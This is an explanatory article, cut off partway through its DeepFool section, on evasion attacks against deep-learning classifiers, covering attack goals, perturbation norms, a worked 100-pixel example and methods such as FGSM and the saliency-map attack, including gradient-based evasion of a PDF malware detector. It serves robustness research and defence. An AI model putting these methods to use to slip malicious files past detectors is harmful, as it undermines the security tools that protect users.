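# Evasion attacks on deep learning: lowering confidence, forcing errors, choosing the wrong label, and universal perturbations

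## What an evasion attack is and what it can aim for

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model, without changing the model itself, to make the model's output go wrong. In the best-known cases the model is an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, and the change is a faint pattern spread over the pixels. In an example from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard's *DeepFool* (2015), a photograph of a whale looks the same to a person after the change, but the classifier's label changes from "whale" to "turtle". Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original a perturbation, written δ.

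Evasion attacks also target malware detectors and spam filters. An attacker can alter a malicious program until a detector classifies it as harmless, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Its taxonomy separates evasion, which happens once a model is in use, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training. Attackers also use evasion outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some by people wearing masks. Researchers also found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples on which a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing perturbations.

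Research concentrates on a more thorough attacker, who calculates the perturbation. Calculating it is partly a way to find rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, but a deliberate search may find it. The EU AI Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also call for measures, where appropriate, against "adversarial examples or model evasion".

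An evasion attack can have several goals. The attacker may want only to lower the classifier's confidence in its label (confidence reduction), to cause any wrong label (untargeted misclassification), or to cause a particular wrong label chosen in advance (targeted misclassification). *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) includes these three in a list of four goals. Another goal, not on that list, is to find a universal perturbation, a single fixed pattern that works when added to most inputs.

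### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, a grey picture is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one per pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel. From these the classifier computes one raw score for each class k, the logit zₖ(x). The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all classes j makes the results add up to 1. The label ŷ(x) is the class with the highest probability, and therefore the highest logit. The confidence is the probability of that label. The formula does not guarantee calibration, which would mean, for example, that predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

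Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If class A leads class B by 1.5, then A is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as probable as B, whatever the other classes score. To shift probability from A to B, an attacker has to shrink this gap. When the gap reaches zero and no other class scores higher, the input lies on a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score.

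The shape of these boundaries is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where

zₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights, one per pixel, and bₖ is a constant called the bias. The dot means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results. In such a classifier, the inputs that share a label fill a region with flat boundaries. A deep network has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, which bend the boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the bent boundaries with flat ones near the current input, move the input to the nearest of these, and repeat until the label changes.

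### How large a change counts as small

An attacker with no limits could replace the whale with a photograph of a turtle, and the new label would be correct. Most research therefore requires the perturbation δ to satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ is some measure of size and ε is the attacker's budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L0 counts the pixels that change. L2 is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

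The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. A perturbation that moves each of 100 pixels by 0.015 has an L∞ norm of 0.015, an L2 norm of 0.15 and an L0 norm of 100. One that moves four pixels by 0.4 has norms of 0.4, 0.8 and 4, so it is larger by the first two measures and smaller by the third. Ordinary image files store each pixel in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if every pixel differs by less than the precision of the data.

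Budgets of this kind are based on the assumption that a small change to an input does not alter its true class. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting picture of the attacker "highly limited". A malware author, for instance, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues still defend norm budgets because the definition is precise enough to test against, and because a model that fails under these tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones. However, a model that withstands attacks within the tight limits may still fail under looser ones.

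*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts evasion attacks into two families. Once a norm is chosen, a fixed-budget attack does as much damage as possible with a perturbation δ whose norm is at most ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest δ that achieves a given result, such as a changed label.

### What the attacker knows, and the gradient

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not, but can usually query the model and see either its probabilities or logits (a score-based attack) or only the label (a decision-based attack). According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also use transfer, which means computing a perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and using it against the victim. Carlini and colleagues advise anyone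 testing a defence to assume a white-box attacker, following the old security principle that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret.

A white-box attacker mainly uses the gradient with respect to the input. For any quantity g that depends on the picture, such as the gap between two logits, the gradient ∇g(x) is a list with one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which g rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses this gradient to adjust the picture while keeping the model's parameters fixed, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust them on fixed pictures.

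While g behaves linearly, an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε raises it most by moving every pixel by the full ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. This raises g by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with n pixels and entries of average magnitude m, the total is εmn. The L∞ norm stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect grows with n, so in a large picture many invisible changes can add up to a big change in the score. Random noise of the same size changes g much less, because the contributions of individual pixels mostly cancel.

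For a linear classifier with two classes, this recipe gives the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, the recipe only approximates the worst case, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

### The goals as formulas

In the formulas below, y is the true label of x, c is a wrong label that the attacker has chosen, and the budget is fixed.

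**Confidence reduction.** With k = ŷ(x), the label before the attack:

minimise pₖ(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The measure is how far the average confidence falls across a set of test inputs, whether or not the labels change. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies a stricter version in which the label must stay the same, ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x). The attacker minimises the lead of class k over the runner-up, pₖ(x + δ) − maxⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ(x + δ). The paper also reports calibration error.

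**Untargeted misclassification.**

find δ such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack success rate is the share of inputs for which the attacker finds such a δ. The defender's measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Measured robust accuracy can overestimate the model's true robustness but not underestimate it, because a better attack might succeed where those tried so far have failed. Both figures depend heavily on the budget ε, so Cinà and colleagues prefer a curve of robust accuracy against ε to a single number. For a minimum-norm attack, the measure is instead the average or median size of the smallest successful δ.

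**Targeted misclassification.**

find δ such that ŷ(x + δ) = c and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The measure is the targeted success rate, the share of inputs that receive exactly the label c. The rate depends on how the attacker picks c, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

**Universal perturbation.**

find one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) for at least a share r of inputs x

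In this problem the attacker computes δ in advance, and it has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, whereas in the other three the attacker sees x first and computes δ for it. Success is measured by the fooling rate, which *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines as the share of inputs whose label changes. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) instead counts the perturbed images whose label is incorrect. The two measures can differ noticeably when the classifier makes many mistakes on clean images, because a picture it already mislabelled can count as fooled under the survey's definition even if its label doesn't change. GoogLeNet, a network often attacked in this literature, had a 31.3% error rate on clean images in the *DeepFool* tests.

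### A worked example with 100 pixels

In a small linear classifier all of these costs can be worked out by hand. Take pictures of 100 pixels and three classes, A, B and C. Let s and t be two lists of 100 entries, each entry +1 or −1, that agree in exactly 50 places. Then s·s = 100 and t·t = 100, while s·t = 0, because the 50 agreements and the 50 disagreements cancel. The weights are s/2 for A, −s/2 for B and t/2 for C, and the biases are 2.25, 2.25 and 0:

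z(A) = s·x/2 + 2.25

z(B) = −s·x/2 + 2.25

z(C) = t·x/2

Adding a multiple of s to a picture moves the logits of A and B in opposite directions without changing C's, while adding a multiple of t changes only C's logit. The budget limits the L∞ norm of the change, and all pixels start near 0.5, so no pixel leaves the valid range.

The first picture has logits (3, 1.5, 0) for A, B and C. Softmax gives A, the correct label, a probability of 0.79. Adding −0.01s, which changes every pixel by 0.01, moves the logits to (2.5, 2, 0) and lowers the confidence to 0.59, but the label is still A. Half the change would also have lowered the confidence, though by less. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) makes the same point about deep networks. An attack on confidence can partly succeed, and it needs smaller perturbations than an attack on the label,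 which fails unless it crosses the decision boundary.

To change the label, the attacker has to close the gap between the logits of the current class and another class. For a linear classifier under an L∞ budget, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate the smallest change per pixel that makes two classes tie by dividing the gap between their logits by the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The gap between A and B is 1.5, and their weights differ by 1 at each of the 100 pixels, so the smallest change is 1.5/100 = 0.015, or about four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Adding −0.015s makes the two classes tie at 2.25, each with probability 0.475, and a larger change in the same direction gives the label B. Adding or subtracting 0.015 at random at each pixel would typically move the gap by only 0.15, a tenth of what the attacker needs.

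Suppose the attacker wants the model to choose C. The gap is now 3, and the weights of A and C differ only at the 50 pixels where s and t disagree, so the formula gives 3/50 = 0.06. Adding slightly more than 0.06t is enough, because C's logit rises above 3 while A stays at 3 and B at 1.5. However, the formula can mislead because it compares only two classes at a time. If the attacker changes only those 50 pixels by 0.06, A and C tie at 1.5, but B rises to 3 and becomes the predicted label. The successful attack, which adds slightly more than 0.06t, gives C a probability of only about 0.45. To give C the 0.79 that A had at the start, the attacker would have to add 0.09t.

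We can add two more pictures, both correctly labelled. The second has logits (3.75, 0.75, 2) and label A. Its prediction flips to B just over 0.03 per pixel, before it would reach C at 0.035. The third has logits (1.75, 2.75, 0.5) and label B, and its prediction flips to A just over 0.01. If the attacker may compute a separate perturbation for each picture, robust accuracy on the three falls to two thirds just past a budget of 0.01, to one third past 0.015 and to zero past 0.03.

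A single perturbation that fools all three pictures is harder to find, because a change that fools some of them can make another harder to fool. Adding just over 0.03 times −s sends the first two to B, but it also widens B's lead on the third from 1 to 4, so the fooling rate stays at two thirds. Fooling all three takes a budget of just over 0.06. The first picture has to go to B or to C. If it goes to B, s·δ must be below −1.5, which rules out A for the third picture, and lifting C above B there then requires t·δ to exceed 6. Since s and t agree in half their entries, |s·δ| + |t·δ| is at most 100 times the budget, so this option needs a budget above 0.075. Sending the first picture to C needs just over 0.06, and the same multiple of t also sends the other two to C, with logits of about (3.75, 0.75, 5) and (1.75, 2.75, 3.5).

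The budgets needed to succeed on all three pictures are then as follows, each figure being a threshold that the attacker must slightly exceed.

| | A separate perturbation for each picture | One perturbation for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Label C | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The table's rows show the outcome the attacker wants, and its columns show how many inputs one perturbation must work on. An attacker can combine any row with any column. When any wrong label will do, sharing one perturbation across the pictures doubles the size needed. When the goal is C, sharing doesn't increase the size, because the direction t already works for every picture and the first picture alone needs the full 0.06.

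These numbers depend on the choice of weights. If the attacker had chosen label B instead of C for the first picture, the targeted attack would have needed a perturbation of 0.015, the same as the untargeted one. For any classifier, however, the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label is at least as large as the smallest that produces any wrong label, because reaching the chosen label achieves both goals. Likewise, a perturbation that has to work on every input in a set must be at least as large as the largest one needed for any single input. Experiments are needed to measure these differences in a deep network.

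In the top right cell, the attacker aimed for any wrong label and got C three times. Similarly, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal perturbations made real networks assign most images to a few "dominant labels", although their method did not target those labels.

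## The first attacks on deep networks and the four goals, 2013 to 2015

Researchers attacked simpler classifiers for about ten years before they turned to deep networks. In *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by changing the text of emails. Lowd and Meek followed soon afterwards. A linear filter gives every word a fixed weight, so an attacker who knows the weights can see which words to add or disguise.

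Many detectors are not linear, so an attacker has to search for a change that gets past them. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which appeared in 2013 and went online in 2017, presented a general way to search and used gradients to get malicious PDF files past a detector. The detector counts about 100 keywords that mark the kinds of object in a file, and from these counts, x, it computes a score g(x), which is positive for files it classes as malicious. The attacker changes the counts step by step in the direction that lowers g fastest, up to a limit on the number of added keywords. The counts may only increase, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one can corrupt the file.

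Biggio and colleagues set the detectors to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary between its two classes. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade. Their scores barely change far from the decision boundary, so the gradient there is close to zero and the search stopped almost at once. The attack worked much better against the networks after Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the file towards known harmless ones, so the networks had seemed strong partly because the search was weak. Carlini and colleagues later warned that an attack may similarly fail against defences that hide the gradient, even though perturbations that would succeed still exist.

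The attacker did not need the detector's parameters. Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate on 100 files and the labels the detector gave them, and perturbations computed on the surrogate were only slightly less successful than those computed on the detector itself. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes the study as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors can be vulnerable, which earlier work had denied.

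A malware detector can give a malicious file only one wrong label, benign, so the attacker chooses how far past the decision boundary to push the file rather than which error to cause. Biggio and colleagues argued for pushing it well past. If a file only just crosses the boundary, the defender can stop it by moving the threshold slightly.

### The nearest image with a chosen label

An image classifier may have a thousand labels, which gives the attacker many wrong ones to choose from. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, let the attacker pick one. They also introduced the term "adversarial example". For a picture x and a wrong label c, they looked for the closest picture that the network labels c:

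minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to ŷ(x + δ) = c, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

This is a minimum-norm attack with a chosen label. Solving it exactly is hard for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a loss, the quantity that training tries to lower. For a softmax classifier the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the desired label. It is near zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. The new problem was:

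minimise λ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, c), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

λ sets how heavily the optimisation penalises the size of the perturbation. If λ is too large, the best solution stays close to x and keeps the old label. If it is too small, the picture gets the label c but with more distortion than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched over values of λ and solved the problem for each one with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients and an estimate of how they change.

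They found an adversarial example for every network and picture they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. One of the networks was AlexNet, which classifies photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. The paper shows a random selection of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labels "ostrich". Across 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

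This was surprising because a network that correctly labels photographs it has never seen should also correctly label a near copy of one it gets right. Such networks also cope well with random noise. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with distortions designed to cause errors on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, designed distortions averaging 0.065 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the same network. Even with a standard deviation of 1, when a person could hardly read the digits, the network classified 51% of the images correctly.

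The perturbations also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They computed perturbations on a network trained on the first half and added them to test images. A network of the same design trained on the second half misclassified 5.9% of these images, compared with 2.4% under random noise of about the same size. When they scaled the perturbations up from 0.062 to 0.1, its error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. A network of a different design trained on the first half misclassified 98% of the scaled-up examples. The weakness was therefore not specific to one training run, although transfer between the halves was far from complete.

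Szegedy and colleagues defined the problem as making the network output a chosen label, but these figures from their digit tests count any wrong label. How often a chosen label transfers from one network to another was therefore still unknown.

They suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny "pockets" of very low probability. A test set would almost never include a picture from one of these pockets, but nearly every picture would have a pocket close to it, much as every real number has a rational number close to it. They also calculated a limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 800,000. Small limits would have ruled out adversarial examples, but limits this large neither rule them out nor prove that they exist.

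### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, proposed a simpler explanation. They showed that when a linear classifier takes images with many pixels, tiny changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in a score. They argued that the same happens in deep networks, which behave almost linearly around a given picture because their designers choose nearly linear parts that are easy to train. A common example is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

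If this is right, an attacker does not need a long search. The worst-case perturbation for a linear classifier should also do great damage to a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues took the loss J for the true label y, computed its gradient with respect to the picture, and moved every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method uses the sign function to replace each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. It needs only one gradient computation, whereas L-BFGS needs many.

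In the linear classifier with 100 pixels and three classes, the first picture has logits (3, 1.5, 0) and the correct label A, and the gradient of the loss is about −0.195s + 0.020t. The first term is larger in magnitude at every pixel, so the method gives the perturbation −εs, which has the same form as the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The label becomes B because B is the nearest class in that direction. The attacker did not choose B, since the loss refers only to the true label.

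Goodfellow and colleagues measured how often the method caused errors and how confident the classifiers were in their wrong labels. The CIFAR-10 dataset in the table contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Maxout is a type of network built from nearly linear units.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
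| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An MNIST budget of 0.25 is large, about 64 brightness steps. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. On ImageNet, they showed a photograph whose predicted label changed at ε = 0.007.

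The maxout networks gave their wrong answers with almost full confidence, although the attack aimed only to cause an error. The radial basis function network is far from linear because its units respond strongly only to inputs near a learned centre. The attack still made it wrong more than half the time, but its confidence fell from an average of 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on its mistakes, so a user could have rejected those answers. Such networks generalise poorly, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues failed to train deeper versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the training data well.

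Goodfellow and colleagues found further evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. As they moved a digit further along the direction found by the method, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This fits the view that the direction matters more than the exact point. It could also explain transfer, if different networks learn similar weights and so share the harmful directions. To test this, they ran two shallower classifiers on adversarial examples made for a maxout network. On examples that both it and the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of the shared mistakes, but not all of them.

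Because the fast gradient sign method takes little compute, it also made training on adversarial examples practical. When Goodfellow and colleagues added these examples to training, the maxout network's error rate under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%.

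These results overstate how safe the network had become. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later wrote that the method was meant to demonstrate linearity, not to serve as a strong test. Repeating the step in small increments gives a much stronger attack.

### Noise that a network labels with confidence

Also in December 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) set out in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* to make images that people cannot recognise but that a network labels with high confidence. Without starting from any particular picture, they used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the best one found so far for each label.

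Fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like static but that a network trained on MNIST labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. For a network trained on ImageNet, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds of changing pixels independently, though 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a second method, which generates regular patterns instead of separate pixels, and its median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. After the MNIST network was retrained to recognise such images as fakes, the algorithm could still produce new ones that fooled it.

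Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolution was unnecessary, at least on small images. They fed a maxout network random noise and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They acknowledged that Nguyen and colleagues had tackled a harder problem, which was to find an image for each class. Random noise is assigned to some classes much more often than others. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% of the false detections were labeled as frogs and none as airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks.

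Goodfellow and colleagues added one gradient step towards a chosen class to images of random noise. The network then gave the chosen label every time for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes, with an average of 75.3% over the ten classes. Without the step, the network confidently assigned some label to the noise 93.4% of the time. This was an early measurement of how much harder it is to get a chosen label than to get any label, but it used noise rather than small changes to a real picture.

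### Four goals in order of difficulty

By 2015 researchers had therefore caused several kinds of error without a common way to compare them. In November of that year Papernot and colleagues listed four goals for an attacker:

1. Confidence reduction.
2. Misclassification: cause any wrong label.
3. Targeted misclassification: produce an input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. The attacker might create a set of speckles that it labels as a digit.
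4. Source/target misclassification: make the classifier assign a particular existing input to a chosen class. The attacker might add a few speckles to a picture of one digit so that it becomes another.

Papernot and colleagues classified Szegedy and colleagues' ostrich pictures as source/target misclassification and Nguyen and colleagues' noise images as targeted misclassification. Most later researchers use "targeted" for what Papernot and colleagues called source/target misclassification, in which the attacker alters an existing picture.

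The list forms the horizontal axis of a diagram. The vertical axis shows five levels of attacker knowledge. The attacker at the top has both the training data and the network with its parameters. The next three have only the network, only similar training data, or only the ability to query the model. The weakest has a collection of inputs and outputs and cannot submit new inputs. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues reproduce the scheme in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) and state that the goals are listed in order of increasing complexity.

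### The saliency-map attack

Papernot and colleagues then built an attack for source/target misclassification by an attacker who has the network's parameters. Earlier methods used the gradient of a loss, which combines all of the network's outputs into one number. Papernot and colleagues instead calculated how every output responds to every pixel. They called this table of rates the forward derivative. Mathematicians know it as the Jacobian:

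∂F(j)/∂xᵢ for every class j and every pixel i

Here F(j) is the network's output for class j. The attacker computes the table by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting at the input.

Papernot and colleagues illustrated the table's use with a tiny two-input network, which they trained to output 1 when both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95, even though 0.43 still rounds to 0. The forward derivative has a sharp peak in that region and is close to zero elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

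For a picture, the attacker wants pixels that raise the output for the chosen class c and lower the others. For each pixel i, let

aᵢ = ∂F(c)/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = the sum of ∂F(j)/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than c

The adversarial saliency map gives each pixel a score:

S(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and S(i) = 0 otherwise

A high score means that brightening the pixel raises the output for the chosen class and lowers the total for the other classes. Papernot and colleagues used the ten values just before the softmax step, because softmax made the derivatives extreme and less informative. These values have no fixed sum, so brightening a pixel can raise both the chosen class's output and the total for the others. If the outputs were probabilities, the second condition would be redundant, because they would always add up to 1 and bᵢ would always equal −aᵢ.

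Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack changes pixels in pairs. It adds the two pixels' a values, adds their b values, and applies the same formula to the sums. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, so it would help the chosen class a lot but also help the others slightly. Another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, so it would hurt the others a lot but also hurt the chosen class slightly. Each scores zero alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55. Larger groups would offer more combinations but take more computation, and a picture of 784 pixels already has 306,936 pairs.

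At each step the attack finds the pair with the highest score, sets both pixels to full brightness and removes them from the search. It then recomputes the forward derivative for the altered picture. It stops when the network outputs the chosen label or when it reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels. It never undoes a change, so it may change more pixels than necessary. This is an L0 limit, which restricts how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. The fast gradient sign method instead changes nearly every pixel by a little.

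### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, which had 99.41% accuracy on the MNIST test set. They took 30,000 pictures and tried to make the network read each one as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change up to 14.5% of the pixels in a picture, which meant at most 112 of 784.

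The attack made the network output the chosen digit in 97.10% of attempts. A successful attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32, and took less than a second. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts, although its successful attacks changed slightly fewer pixels.

The changes are visible as speckles, so Papernot and colleagues tested whether 349 people recruited online could still recognize the original digits. Participants correctly named 95.3% of the digits in unaltered pictures, about 90% when up to 14.29% of the pixels were changed, and 71% when more were changed.

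The digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard starting points, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy ones. As chosen labels, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to produce and 1 and 7 were very hard, with 1 having the lowest success rates and the most changed pixels. This may be partly because the method brightens pixels. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a dark background, so brightening pixels adds strokes, which makes it easier to turn a 1 into an 8 than an 8 into a 1.

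Papernot and colleagues turned these differences into a measure of hardness for each pair of digits, which combines the number of changed pixels with the success rate at nine limits. They could also predict hardness fairly well without running the attack, by counting the pairs of pixels with a score above zero at the first step. The fewer such pairs there were, the harder the target tended to be. They hoped that defenders could use this count to find vulnerable inputs in advance. In a preliminary test of another defence, they added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data. The attack still usually worked, but its success rate fell by 7.2% and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5%.

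### How well the order of the goals holds up

Papernot and colleagues ranked the four goals by difficulty but tested only the one they ranked hardest, source/target misclassification. Their high success rate shows that this goal was achievable on a small digit classifier, but it does not measure how much easier the other goals would have been on the same pictures.

They followed the class probabilities during the attack and found that harder pairs of original and chosen classes needed more changes before the picture left its original class. After that, reaching the chosen class took a similar number of changes for all pairs. In these tests, then, much of the variation in the number of changes came from leaving the original class, which any misclassification requires. The comparison is imperfect because the attack aimed for the chosen class from the start. An attacker who wanted any error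 might have needed fewer changes to leave the original class.

Part of the order follows from the definitions. For a given picture, forcing a chosen wrong label takes at least as large a perturbation as forcing whichever wrong label is easiest. Targeted misclassification, as Papernot and colleagues define it, is harder to rank because the attacker may choose the input. Someone who wants a digit reader to output 7 can write a 7. This is an attack only under a further condition, such as requiring that people not recognise the digit.

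Chakraborty and colleagues describe the goal differently. In their example, a traffic-sign classifier labels "any input image" as a "go" sign. If "any" means "every", the attacker has to succeed on all inputs, which is harder than source/target misclassification on one of them. The goal's position on the axis therefore depends on what "any" means.

Confidence reduction has a similar problem, because Papernot and colleagues do not specify how far the confidence must fall. It is the easiest goal only if a modest reduction counts as success. In the linear classifier with 100 pixels, a slight reduction took less than the 0.015 per pixel needed to change the first picture's label. Making the classifier as uncertain as possible takes 0.06 per pixel, four times as much as a wrong label, because all three logits must be equal to bring the confidence down to one third, the lowest possible with three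 classes.

For years nobody tested confidence reduction on deep networks. In 2018, Serban and colleagues included it in their own list of goals but noted that the literature on adversarial examples had not explored it. Direct experiments began in 2021.

Their list had only three goals: confidence reduction, misclassification, and a single targeted goal, in which the attacker modifies an input to get a specific class. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues, including Papernot, also treated "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for one kind of attack. Merging the two makes sense for research on small perturbations, which always start from an original picture, but it leaves out the noise images of Nguyen and colleagues, which have no original class.

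Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that the list does not fit every application. A defender of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, not about harmless programs that the detector flags. When a classifier has only two classes, any wrong label is also the one the attacker wants, so misclassification and source/target misclassification become the same goal. The attack on PDF files by Biggio and colleagues is an example.

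The current NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks mainly by which property of the system the attacker wants to violate. For predictive AI, which includes classifiers, its index groups attacks under availability, integrity, privacy and the supply chain. Evasion comes under integrity, and Papernot and colleagues also treated all four of their goals as attacks on integrity. The index still distinguishes attacks by what the attacker knows, with a separate entry for black-box evasion. It has no separate entries for lowering confidence, causing any error or causing a chosen error, and it uses the word "targeted" only for a kind of poisoning. For generative AI, the index does not list evasion. Attacks through the input appear there mainly as prompt injection, in which the attacker writes text that makes a model depart from its instructions.

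## Forcing any wrong label and measuring how often it works, 2015 to 2026

Researchers usually test defences against untargeted misclassification, because a classifier that withstands every attempt to cause an error also withstands attempts to cause a specific wrong label. Testers also don't have to decide which wrong labels to try. However, a weak attack makes a vulnerable classifier look robust, and much of the work since 2015 has gone into finding attacks strong enough to make the test results reliable.

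### DeepFool and the nearest boundary

The fast gradient sign method uses its whole perturbation budget in one step, so a successful attack shows that the budget was large enough, but not how much smaller a change would have worked. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool to estimate the smallest change that causes an error, measured mainly with the L2 norm.

For a linear classifier that currently outputs label A, the shortest perturbation to the boundary with another class k has a closed form:

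δₖ = (z_A(x) − zₖ(x)) / ‖wₖ − w_A‖₂² × (wₖ − w_A)

Its length is the gap between the two logits divided by the L2 norm of the difference between the two classes' weights. The attacker calculates this length for every other class and chooses the smallest. For the first picture in the 100-pixel classifier, the gap to B is 1.5 and the weight difference has norm 10, so the distance is 0.15. The gap to C is 3 and the norm is about 7.1, so the distance is 0.42. The boundary with B is therefore the nearest, and the formula gives −0.015s, the same perturbation that solved the problem under an L∞ budget.

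A deep network has no fixed weights for each class, so DeepFool uses the gradients of the logits instead:

1. Calculate every logit and its gradient at the current picture.
2. Treat the network as linear, with these gradients as its weights, and find the nearest boundary.
3. Move the picture to that boundary.
4. If the label is still the original one, repeat from the new picture.

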